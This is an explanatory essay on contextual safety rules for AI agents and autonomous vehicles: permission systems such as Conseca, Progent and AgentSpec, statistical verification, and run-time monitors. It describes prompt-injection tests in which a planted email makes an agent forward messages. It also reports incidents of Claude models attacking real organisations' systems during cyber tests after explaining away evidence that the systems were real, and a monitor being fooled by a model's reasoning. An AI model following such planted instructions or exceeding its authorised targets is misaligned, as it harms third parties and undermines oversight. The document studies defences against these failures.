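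Contextual integrity, a privacy theory developed by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, holds that a flow of information is appropriate when it fits the norms of the setting where it occurs. A patient expects a doctor to pass test results to a specialist, but not to the patient's employer. The sender and the information are the same in both cases, but only the first flow fits the norms of medical care. A permission worded only as "may share test results" would allow both because it doesn't specify the recipient.

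Before Claude Code uploads code in auto mode, a second model checks whether the destination is public, private or trusted, because an upload that is routine for one destination can be a leak at another.

*Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) extends contextual integrity from flows of information to actions in general. For example, deleting the only copy of a contract can do harm without moving any information.

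### Rules written for one task

The Conseca system writes a new set of rules for each task. A language model receives the user's request, descriptions of the tools, and information that the developer has chosen to trust, such as file names and email addresses. It doesn't receive the contents of emails or files, where an attacker could hide instructions. For each tool, the model writes whether the agent may use it, what the inputs must look like, and why. Ordinary code then checks every action against those rules, so even a persuasive email can't get a forbidden action approved.

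They tested Conseca on 20 office tasks, using Gemini 1.5 Pro, which is now an old model:

| Rules | Tasks completed, out of 20 | Blocked inappropriate actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.0 | No |
| Fixed, allowing everything except deletion | 12.2 | No |
| Fixed, forbidding all changes | 0.0 | Yes |
| Conseca | 12.0 | Yes |

Like the parked vehicle, the agent in the third row is safe because it does nothing. In the cases that mattered, Conseca blocked as much as the third row's rules did, and the agent still completed about as many tasks as it did under the permissive rules.

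Tsai and Bagdasarian tested for inappropriate actions by planting an email with instructions to forward all messages about urgent security flaws. Without rules, the agent forwarded them even when the user had only asked it to sort email. Conseca blocked the forwarding in every task except "perform the tasks in urgent emails". The model that writes Conseca's rules can't read the emails, so it couldn't determine which ones the agent should follow in that task.

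The generated rules can also be wrong. In one printed example, the explanation says the recipient must be on a list of colleagues, but the pattern accepts any address containing the company's domain, even as part of a longer domain. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that Conseca assumes its rule-writing model is safe, and that a hijacked agent can look for harmful actions the rules still permit.

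### Rules that change during the task

Sometimes it becomes clear what a task requires only after the agent has started it. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to carry out a to-do list that Alice has emailed. At first, the rules allow the agent only to find that email. The list includes summarizing recent messages and posting the summary to the user's account on the chat service Slack, so the agent now needs permission to read email and post to Slack. One of the recent messages contains a hidden instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger.

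A language model proposes new rules as the agent learns more, and a separate program checks whether they loosen the old ones. Let A(P) be the set of actions that rules P allow. New rules P′ take effect automatically only if

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

A change to the rules takes effect automatically only if the old rules already allow everything the new ones do. A program called an SMT solver checks this by searching for an action that the new rules permit and the old ones forbid. If it finds one, the change needs approval. Limiting Slack messages to the user's own account goes through automatically, while adding permission to send email has to wait for approval. So an attacker who fools the language model still can't add a permission without approval.

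Progent cut the success rate of attacks from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, a set of everyday office and banking tasks, and from 70.3% to 3.9% on another benchmark, ASB. Shi and colleagues report that the agents still performed their legitimate tasks about as well. The researchers approved every request for more permission in these tests, to imitate a careless user. The solver's guarantee therefore contributed nothing to the results, which depended on how well the language model wrote the rules. Without updates, the first set of rules cut the AgentDojo rate to 2.5%.

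The guarantee matters for a careful user. Only 6% of the updates on AgentDojo needed approval, few enough that someone might read the prompts. But the guarantee can't help against an attack that stays within the rules, such as a web page that persuades a shopping agent to prefer one seller's product.

### Rules written by people

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) takes a simpler approach in which a person usually writes the rule. Each rule has an event that triggers it, a condition to check, and a response, such as stopping the agent or asking the user. The paper's example is the instruction "transfer $100 to Bob", where Bob is the user's son. The rule checks every transfer and asks for confirmation if the recipient isn't a verified family member. The agent can therefore send the son his allowance without asking, but needs confirmation to pay a new colleague who is also called Bob.

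AgentSpec stopped more than 90% of unsafe actions by coding agents and all the hazardous actions in its tests of household robots. It also kept simulated self-driving cars within the law in every test. When OpenAI's o1 model wrote the rules instead, they caught only about 71% of the hazards in the robot tests and prevented violations in five of eight driving scenarios. Later models would probably do better, but a person should still review rules that protect anything valuable.

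Auto mode and Auto-review, the main commercial products of 2026 in this area, rely less on written rules. A model judges each action the agent proposes, so these products can handle cases that no rule covers. Claude Code's reviewer normally doesn't receive the web pages and files that the agent has read, a precaution similar to the one Conseca uses for its rule writer.

A reviewing model's judgement is less dependable than a fixed rule. If a user tells Claude Code not to upload anything yet, the reviewing model treats that as a limit. But it finds the limit by rereading the conversation, and the message may be lost when the software shortens a long conversation to save space. Anthropic recommends a fixed rule for anything that needs a guarantee. It is probably best to use fixed rules for what the agent must never do, generated rules for the task at hand, and a reviewing model for the remaining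 actions.

### Paying this month's invoices

Suppose the owner of a small company tells an agent in November to "pay this month's invoices". The agent could receive a rule that allows a payment only if all of these conditions hold:

- The payee is on the company's list of suppliers, and the bank account matches the one on file.
- The amount matches the invoice and is no more than $5,000.
- The invoice has a November date, and the company hasn't already paid it.
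- The total paid so far, including this payment, is no more than $12,000.

The software holds any other payment and asks the owner. The bank details have to come from the company's own records, because anyone can email an invoice with a false account number. The total also needs a limit, because Conseca checks each action separately and a $5,000 limit per payment would still allow a hundred payments of $4,900.

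Four invoices arrive:

| Invoice | Amount | Date | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | $840 | 5 November | Paid |
| Web hosting, with a new bank account | $120 | 3 November | Held, rightly |
| Unknown consultancy | $2,900 | 10 November | Held, rightly |
| Rent, due on 15 November | $3,500 | 28 October | Held, wrongly |

The owner obviously wanted to pay the rent, but the rule blocks it. The rule's writer took "this month's invoices" to mean invoices dated this month, while the owner meant bills to pay this month. Switching to the due date would allow the rent but block an invoice dated 20 November and due in December, which the owner may also have wanted to pay. As with "safe distance" in traffic law, the original words don't determine exactly what the rule should allow.

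The owner can fix this easily if the software asks a specific question, such as "The rent invoice is dated October but due on 15 November. Should I pay it?" A general request to loosen the date rule would be worse, because the owner might approve it without noticing what else the looser rule would allow.

If the owner is travelling and can't answer, the software needs a default. Suppose late rent costs $50 and a payment to a fraudster loses the full $3,500. Paying is better on average only if the chance of fraud is below about 1.4%, since 50 / (50 + 3,500) ≈ 0.014. The chance is probably lower for a landlord whose bank account hasn't changed. It is probably much higher for the web hosting bill with a new account number, so waiting is the better default there.

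### When the agent misjudges the context

A contextual rule works only if the system correctly identifies its context. In 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. They applied the permission for a simulation to real systems. A sensible rule for such tests is that a model may attack the practice target and nothing else.

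Anthropic first described three of the incidents in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) and attributed them mainly to operational failures. It thought the models had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of the simulation. In September, Anthropic withdrew that explanation in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). It said the models had disregarded or misread strong evidence that the systems were real, and had pursued their task recklessly.

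Claude Mythos 5 kept stating that it was in a simulation. When Anthropic reran parts of the test with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much the same, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Copies of the model that received the same evidence without the task history were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real. The evidence was therefore clear enough to understand, but working on the task seems to have distorted how the model interpreted it.

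Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but wrongly assumed the company was part of the exercise, partly because it had the same name as the fictional target. The instructions hadn't stated which systems were in scope. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. A clear list of permitted targets might have prevented this incident, but it would be less reliable with a model that explains away evidence, unless something outside the model enforces it.

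An internal research model did stop when it realised that the systems were real. In most of Anthropic's reruns, though, it carried on.

The agent's account of its situation is therefore a poor basis for deciding which rules apply, and it can also mislead other software. One of Anthropic's monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it concluded from the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated. Auto mode's reviewer would have blocked two of the three incidents that Anthropic studied in depth.

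In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, took severely harmful actions in roughly 30% of runs, compared with 80% for Mythos 5. They did so only after stating, correctly this time, that the environment was simulated, so the result doesn't show how often they would take such actions on a real system.

A safer design establishes the context outside the agent. Anthropic believes that the incidents wouldn't have happened if the tests had been cut off from the internet as intended. When the context is uncertain, the system should apply the rules for the real world, because mistaking the real world for a simulation can harm third parties, while the opposite mistake only spoils a test.

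Similarly, the company might test the invoice agent with pretend money and remove the $5,000 limit for the test. If someone then connects the test to the real bank account by mistake, an instruction to "check whether this is a test" is weak protection. The payment service should enforce the limit on every account that holds real money, whether or not the agent thinks it is in a test.

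## Verifying a system whose settings and rules change

Suppose a commander wants the supply vehicle to accept more risk for casualties. Engineers encode this as "if a patient is on board, allow a 2% chance of losing the vehicle; otherwise, allow 0.3%". Before relying on the vehicle, someone has to answer three questions:

- Does the vehicle obey the encoded rule? It might choose a route that it rates at 0.3% when the true risk is 1%.
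- Does the encoded rule match what the commander meant? The vehicle drives out empty to collect the casualty, so the rule makes it cautious on a leg where the commander probably wanted speed.
- Does the vehicle identify its context correctly? A weight sensor might register a crate of batteries as a patient.

Checking whether the vehicle obeys the rule and checking whether the rule is right require different evidence. Thousands of test drives could confirm that the vehicle obeys the rule without revealing that the rule is wrong, while the commander might spot the mistake in minutes from a list of example trips.

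### The cost of testing every combination

If a system fails with probability p on each independent trial, it gets through N trials without a failure with probability (1 − p)^N. To show with 95% confidence that p is below 0.1%, engineers need enough trials that a system with p = 0.1% would pass only 5% of the time:

0.999^N ≤ 0.05, so N ≥ 2,995

Verifying one setting in one context takes about 3,000 failure-free trials. Five settings in 20 contexts make 100 combinations, which need about 300,000 trials. At 15 minutes per trial, one vehicle driving day and night would take more than eight years to complete them.

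Even then, the 95% confidence applies to each claim separately. If the true failure rate were just above 0.1% in all 100 combinations, about five would pass by luck. To be 95% confident in all 100 claims together, engineers can limit the chance of error for each claim to 0.05%, a hundredth of 5%. Each combination then needs about 7,600 trials, or 760,000 in total.

These figures also assume that the vehicle never fails during the trials. A single failure raises the requirement from 3,000 trials to about 4,700. A vehicle ten times better than required still has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 3,000 trials, so about a quarter of the combinations would need extra testing.

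Trials at a fixed setting also don't test the change from one setting to another. Five settings allow 20 different changes. Testing each change in 20 contexts makes 400 combinations, or 1.2 million trials at 3,000 per combination. The Department of Defense's *Unmanned System Safety Engineering Precepts Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2021) includes a separate design requirement that an unmanned system should "safely and verifiably change modes and states" and prevent hazardous transitions.

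Pooling the results from all contexts hides those in which the system performs badly, though it would save a lot of testing. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, tested an object detector on photographs taken from cars. It found 65% of the people overall, but only 5 of 22 in fog at dawn or dusk. With so few people, the true rate in those conditions could be anywhere from about 8% to 45%, but even 45% is far below the pooled rate.

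### Testing fewer combinations

The simplest way to reduce testing is to narrow the range of permitted settings. Removing two of the five cuts the total from 300,000 trials to 180,000.

Proving that risk never falls as the setting rises saves more testing, because the top setting is then at least as risky as any lower one, and testing it covers them all. Testing 20 contexts this way takes 60,000 trials, or about 120,000 if the claims about all 20 must hold together.

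Engineers can't take this for granted. In the boat tests described earlier, one of the most cautious settings did worst. Here is how that can happen to the supply vehicle. Suppose it stops at the edge of open ground. Each minute, it crosses with probability x and otherwise waits for a better moment. Crossing has a 1% chance of loss, and each minute of waiting has a 0.1% chance because a drone may find the vehicle. If L is the overall chance of loss, then

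L = 0.01x + (1 − x)(0.001 + 0.999L)

because a vehicle that waits and survives is back where it started. Solving for L gives

L = (0.001 + 0.009x) / (0.001 + 0.999x)

| Chance of crossing each minute (x) | Overall chance of loss (L) |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1.0% |
| 50% | 1.1% |
| 10% | 1.9% |
| 1% | 9.9% |

The most hesitant vehicle is about ten times as likely to be lost as the boldest, so an engineer who tested only the boldest setting would report a 1% risk and miss the much higher risk at the lowest setting. Because L moves in only one direction as the setting increases, testing only the lowest setting is enough.

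Software can look for such patterns in a parametric Markov chain, a model in which a system moves between states with probabilities that depend on a parameter such as x. *Are Parametric Markov Chains Monotonic?* (2019) presents an algorithm that checks whether the chance of reaching a given state always moves in one direction as the parameter rises. The algorithm found this pattern in several benchmarks, and using the result made later analysis faster, sometimes by orders of magnitude. In general, though, the check is as hard as the analysis it is meant to simplify. *Analyzing Value Functions of States in Parametric Markov Chains* (Engelen, Pérez and Rao, 2025) speeds up the check by merging states that have the same chance of reaching the target.

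Such a proof applies only to the model, whose figures for crossing and waiting may be wrong. Running a few hundred trials at each of the other settings as well would take little effort and help guard against such errors, since 300 trials without a failure are enough to rule out a failure rate above 1%.

### Checking every setting at once

Model checking can cover a whole range of settings without testing them one by one. Jansen, Junges and Katoen (2022), in *Parameter Synthesis in Markov Models*, survey the methods. The basic task is to prove that

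for every setting v in the range R, the probability of failure at v is at most Δ

In the open-ground example, the chance of loss is below 2% for every x from 10% to 100%, so that range passes. The range from 1% to 100% doesn't, because only some of its values meet the limit. The software can then split the range and report that values above about 9% are acceptable. An engineer could use that figure as the lower end of the permitted range.

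One method uses an imaginary opponent who picks the worst value in the range separately at every state. If the system stays within the limit against this opponent, it does so at every fixed setting in the range. If it doesn't, fixed settings may still meet the limit, because the opponent can change the value from state to state. The software therefore splits the range and tries again.

That extra freedom is useful when an operator can change the setting during a trip. Proving that each fixed setting is safe doesn't cover such changes. Suppose one setting sends the vehicle over the left bridge and another over the right. Both settings may be safe, but a vehicle that keeps switching between them drives back and forth in view of the enemy. A system that passes against the opponent is also safe under these changes, as long as the model includes every effect of a change.

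According to Jansen and colleagues, current methods can handle models with millions of states and thousands of parameters. The general problem is very hard when the number of parameters is unlimited, but for Markov chains with a fixed number of parameters it takes only polynomial time. A system with one or two risk settings is therefore much easier to check than one with a long list of uncertain quantities.

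Most of these methods need a finite list of states, but a vehicle's position and speed vary continuously. *Supermartingale Certificates for Parametric MDPs* (Mallik and Žikelić, 2026) gives the first verification algorithms for parametric models with continuous states and actions. The algorithms treat the parameter as part of the state, much as engineers can include a risk setting in the state to keep a system deterministic. The proof uses a score that never rises on average as the system runs. If the score is never negative, starts at 0.001 and has to reach 1 before a failure, the chance of failure is at most 0.1%. Mallik and Žikelić have tested this only on random walks, which are far simpler than a vehicle in traffic.

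Another approach, which needs less computation, is to check a sample of settings and fit a curve through the results. *PAC Approximation and DIRECT Optimization for Parametric Markov Models* (Chi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows how to establish, with a chosen confidence, that the curve is accurate to within a known margin for all but a small fraction of settings. This is useful for finding promising settings but weak as a safety guarantee, because if the curve may be wrong for 1% of settings, the operator's preferred setting could be among them.

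### Guarantees from samples

All of these methods need a model. Akella, Dixit and colleagues (2022), in *Sample-Based Bounds for Coherent Risk Measures*, show how to limit tail risk using only trials. Engineers run N independent trials and record the highest cost. With confidence

1 − (1 − ε)^N

at most a fraction ε of future trials will cost more than that. This is the formula behind the figure of 3,000 trials. If the longest of 2,995 trips takes 40 minutes, the operator can be 95% confident that no more than 1 trip in 1,000 will take longer.

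But the remaining trips could be arbitrarily bad. To limit the average cost, engineers also need to know the worst possible cost, u:

average ≤ (1 − ε) × highest observed cost + ε × u

If losing the vehicle is the worst case and counts as 640 minutes, the average is at most 40.6 minutes. By similar reasoning, CVaR for the worst 10% of trips is at most 46 minutes. These limits hold only if future trips resemble the trials, with the same setting and conditions.

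A system that chooses its own setting from experience breaks that assumption, because its earlier choices determine what data it has. A vehicle that has always been cautious knows little about bold settings. Guo, Prinster and colleagues (2026), in *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning*, present a method for this case. In each round, the system does the following:

1. It updates its control policy using the data so far.
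2. For each setting on a finite list, it estimates the risk in the next round. Past decisions count for more if this setting would be likely to repeat them.
3. It adds a safety margin large enough to cover the biggest underestimate anywhere on the list, with a chosen probability such as 90%.
4. It picks a setting whose estimate plus margin is within the risk limit. If there is none, it uses a fallback control policy.

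The margin has to cover the whole list because picking a setting that looks safe favours settings with estimates that happen to make them look safer than they are. If 20 unsafe settings each had an independent 5% chance of looking safe, there would be a 64% chance that at least one of them looked safe.

An earlier method, conformal policy control, keeps only the expected risk below the limit. Nine rounds at 5% risk and one at 50% average 9.5%, which would satisfy a 10% limit even though one round far exceeded it. Guo and colleagues instead cap how often the risk exceeds the limit.

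They tested the method on diagnosing breast cancer, picking stocks, and answering safety questions. In all three tests, it had the lowest risk of the methods compared and stayed within the limit as often as intended. In a fourth test, on removing false statements from medical answers, it was less conservative than Learn-then-Test. That older method also gives a high-probability guarantee but needs independent data from unchanging conditions.

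None of the tests involved vehicles. The guarantee is also asymptotic, so it holds only as the amount of data grows without bound and is weakest early on, when it matters most for a new system. Even with unlimited data, the risk can exceed its limit in a chosen share of rounds, which was 10% or 20% in the main tests. The guarantee assumes a fallback already known to be safe enough, which is often the hardest part to provide.

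### Run-time assurance

Run-time assurance also relies on a fallback, but engineers do not try to prove that the main controller is safe. Instead, they add a run-time monitor, a simple and separately checked program that hands control to the fallback when the system is about to cross a limit. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes the simplex design, in which the monitor switches from one controller to the other rather than gradually blending the two.

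The standards body ASTM published the current aircraft version, F3269-21, as *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021). Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, in *ASTM F3269*, explain the design, based on a draft of that edition. It works like this:

1. The untrusted controller, such as a neural network, proposes a command.
2. An input manager checks the sensor data for consistency before the trusted parts use them.
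3. The monitor compares the aircraft's behaviour with a trigger threshold.
4. If the aircraft crosses the threshold, a switch gives control to a recovery function, the fallback.
5. Once the aircraft is back in its normal region, the switch may return control, with safeguards against rapid toggling.

The threshold has to leave enough room for the fallback to work. *Certified Control* (2021) describes the usual choice, the edge of the recovery region, which is the set of states from which the fallback can always keep the system safe. Suppose the supply vehicle is driving towards a minefield at 10 metres per second. If the fallback takes half a second to act and then brakes at 4 m/s², the vehicle needs

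10 × 0.5 + 10² / (2 × 4) = 17.5 metres

to stop. The monitor must therefore switch while the minefield is at least 17.5 metres away, whatever the risk setting.

This can greatly reduce testing. If the monitor and fallback work from every state that the main controller can reach, engineers can verify them once for each context instead of at every setting. According to ASTM, developers can also upgrade the untrusted controller after approval with few changes to the certification. However, the trusted parts must meet the assurance level that the main controller would otherwise have needed.

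The risk setting still affects safety, because a bold setting uses the fallback more often. Suppose the fallback fails once in 1,000 uses. If a cautious setting triggers it once in 1,000 trips, the fallback fails on one trip in a million, while a bold setting that triggers it once in 10 trips raises that to one in 10,000.

### Where run-time assurance breaks down

Sometimes there is no safe fallback. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) warns that a fail-safe manoeuvre might cause a collision when other road users don't behave as expected. In an example from *Physical AI* (2026), a robot carrying a mug can put it down only if it can reach a suitable surface. For an aircraft, Nagarajan and colleagues say that wherever no monitor or no recovery function works, designers must build one or forbid operation there. A military vehicle in the open may have no safe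 option, and its assurance documents should then give the estimated risk of the least dangerous one instead of calling it safe.

The monitor can also share a fault with the controller it watches. If the controller and the monitor each fail independently on one trip in 1,000, both fail on one trip in a million. But if a tenth of the controller's failures come from a dirty camera that also makes the monitor fail, both fail on at least one trip in 10,000. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) notes that monitors, planners and recovery systems may share sensors, clocks and internal representations. It recommends stating any assumption of independence openly and testing failed handovers. A separate sensor for the monitor, such as a simple radar, would help more than a second program that uses the same camera.

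Monitors can also fail, for example because of stale data or a wrong threshold. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends specifying, for each condition, the assumption being monitored, the signal and how often it updates, the threshold, the response and its deadline, and who has authority to resolve the problem.

The third weakness matters most for contextual rules, because the limit may depend on context. On wet ground, the vehicle might brake at only 2 m/s² and need 30 metres to stop. A monitor that still switches at 17.5 metres would let it slide 12.5 metres into the minefield. A fixed 30-metre limit would be safe in both conditions but needlessly restrictive on dry ground.

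In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) offer a compromise. Before deployment, they calculate recovery regions for many small ranges of conditions. While the robot runs, software combines the regions that fit the current conditions, so it doesn't have to do the hard calculations then. It can also switch between several fallbacks, for example to recover faster.

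The design was tested in two kinds of simulation and on a real wheeled robot following a path. It stayed safe when faults were deliberately introduced, and it protected a robot driven by a controller that had learned by imitation. Each decision took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst, less than a tenth of the time available. But choosing the right recovery region requires correct information about conditions, so a vehicle that mistakes wet ground for dry would still switch too late.

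### Recognising the context

Engineers call the conditions in which a system should work safely its operational design domain. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) points out that safety claims apply only within this domain, so the system has to detect when it leaves. According to *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026), a car that fails to detect this may seem to drive normally, but if something then breaks, nobody can guarantee that it can still stop safely.

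Testers can easily miss this kind of failure by telling the software which context it is in. Suppose a vehicle fails on 0.1% of trips when it identifies the context correctly and on 5% when it doesn't. If it gets the context wrong on 2% of trips, its overall failure rate is

0.98 × 0.1% + 0.02 × 5% ≈ 0.2%

which is twice what the tests would show.

Ünal, Dierend and colleagues (2026), in *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain*, tried using vision-language models to recognise 232 features of a driving scene, such as road markings and weather. With this approach, engineers can add a feature by describing it instead of training a new detector. It worked best when the prompt gave definitions, asked for step-by-step reasoning, and split the job among several "experts". But the dataset has only ten images of each feature, mostly taken in daytime. Even if a model recognises a feature in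 all ten, we can be 95% confident only that it finds that feature at least 74% of the time. The trials on this dataset also didn't measure false alarms, which could make a car stop or change its rules for no reason.

Context errors can corrupt the safety evidence too. When Herd and colleagues deliberately mislabelled clear-day results as fog, the detector's estimated performance in fog rose, especially where there was little real data. Their method reduces this problem by splitting uncertain evidence between contexts. If the software is 80% sure that it is in rain, a failure counts as 0.8 of a failure in rain and 0.2 of a failure in dry weather. This helps only if the software's confidence is accurate, so engineers should check context labels against an independent source, such as weather records.

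### Checking what a rule means

To check whether an encoded rule matches its author's intention, reviewers can judge a set of example situations and compare their answers with the software's. For the casualty rule, the comparison might look like this:

| Situation | Risk limit under the encoded rule | Commander's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Carrying a soldier who is bleeding | 2% | 2% |
| Driving out empty to collect that soldier | 0.3% | 2% |
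| Carrying a soldier with a broken wrist | 2% | 0.3% |
| Driving home after the medics have unloaded the soldier | 0.3% | 0.3% |

A reviewer who saw only the first and last rows would approve the rule. The best test cases are pairs that differ in one fact, such as how badly the soldier is hurt, because they show where the rule's result changes. Reviewers should also give their own answers before seeing the software's result, so that it doesn't anchor them. If two commanders disagree about the broken wrist, someone has to settle what the order means before better software can help.

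Different rules need different reviewers. A lawyer can judge whether a court would accept a car's behaviour, and an experienced driver can tell whether it would surprise drivers behind it. For rules of engagement, a commander and a legal adviser should both review the cases.

Software can search for contradictions, as it can in traffic codes and mission orders. It can also find gaps, such as a missing instruction for when the sensor can't tell whether the passenger is a patient. But it wouldn't find the mistake about driving out empty, because the rule gives a clear and consistent answer there.

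Language models can draft encoded rules, but even a low error rate per rule may be too high for a large set. A model that mistranslated 1% of rules would have an 87% chance of making at least one mistake in a set of 200. In the AgentSpec tests, the rules that an older model wrote missed more than a quarter of the household-robot hazards.

Researchers can count errors by having a solver look for a trip on which a formula and an expert's version give different answers. They can then show that trip to a lawyer or commander, since the expert's version may be the wrong one. This is better than checking that the formula is valid logic, which misses formulas with the wrong meaning, or comparing its text with the expert's, which penalises harmless differences in wording.

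Some intentions are hard to turn into formulas. *Beyond Human Error*, from the CRUSER robotics consortium at the Naval Postgraduate School, says that no current method links the properties people want from a whole system to software requirements that engineers can verify. It describes this as a particular problem for teams of people and machines.

### What an assurance case must cover

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. If an operator can change the settings, the argument has to cover the changes too. For each permitted change, it should state:

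- who may make the change, and how the system checks their authority
- which contexts allow it, and how the system recognises them
- what evidence supports the new setting in those contexts
- how the system moves to the new setting without becoming unsafe on the way
- what it does if it can't complete the change or loses its radio link
- why the benefit justifies the added risk, and who bears that risk

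Little practical help is available for the last item. The University of York's *Evaluating risks and benefits of RAS operation*, part of its guidance on robotics and autonomous systems, says that a decision to approve a system should justify such trade-offs and account for uncertainty in them. The text under its "Practical guidance" heading is only "To be determined".

The Department of Defense guide is more specific about mode changes. It notes that a state can be safe in one mode and unsafe in another. Armed weapons, for example, are acceptable when engaging a target but not during transport. The guide also describes "flexible autonomy", which lets people switch autonomous behaviours on or off after deployment without reprogramming the system, for instance when rules of engagement change. Such switching must not compromise the system's safety functions.

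A change should need renewed approval when it takes the system outside what the existing evidence covers. For the supply vehicle, that would work out roughly as follows:

| Change | Renewed approval? |
|---|---|
| The dispatcher picks another setting within the permitted range | No, if the evidence covers that setting in that context |
| The dispatcher wants a setting above the permitted range | Yes |
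| Engineers update the route planner but not the monitor or fallback | Usually not, but they should check how often the fallback now takes over |
| Engineers replace a camera that the monitor uses | Yes |
| The unit moves from dry plains to snow | Yes, for the new context |
| The planner keeps learning during missions | Yes, before the vehicle relies on what it learned for safety |

ASTM wants to make software upgrades easy, while the Department of Defense's guide says that learning after validation nullifies the validation. These positions are compatible if the monitor and fallback stay fixed and can handle anything the new software does. If they can't, the old evidence no longer covers the system.

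Correcting the meaning of a rule can also require new approval. Suppose the engineers fix the casualty rule so that the vehicle also accepts a 2% risk on its way to collect someone. The permitted range and the planner's code stay the same, but the highest permitted chance of losing the vehicle on a round trip rises from about 2.3% to about 4%. Whoever approved the original figure should have a chance to reject the increase.
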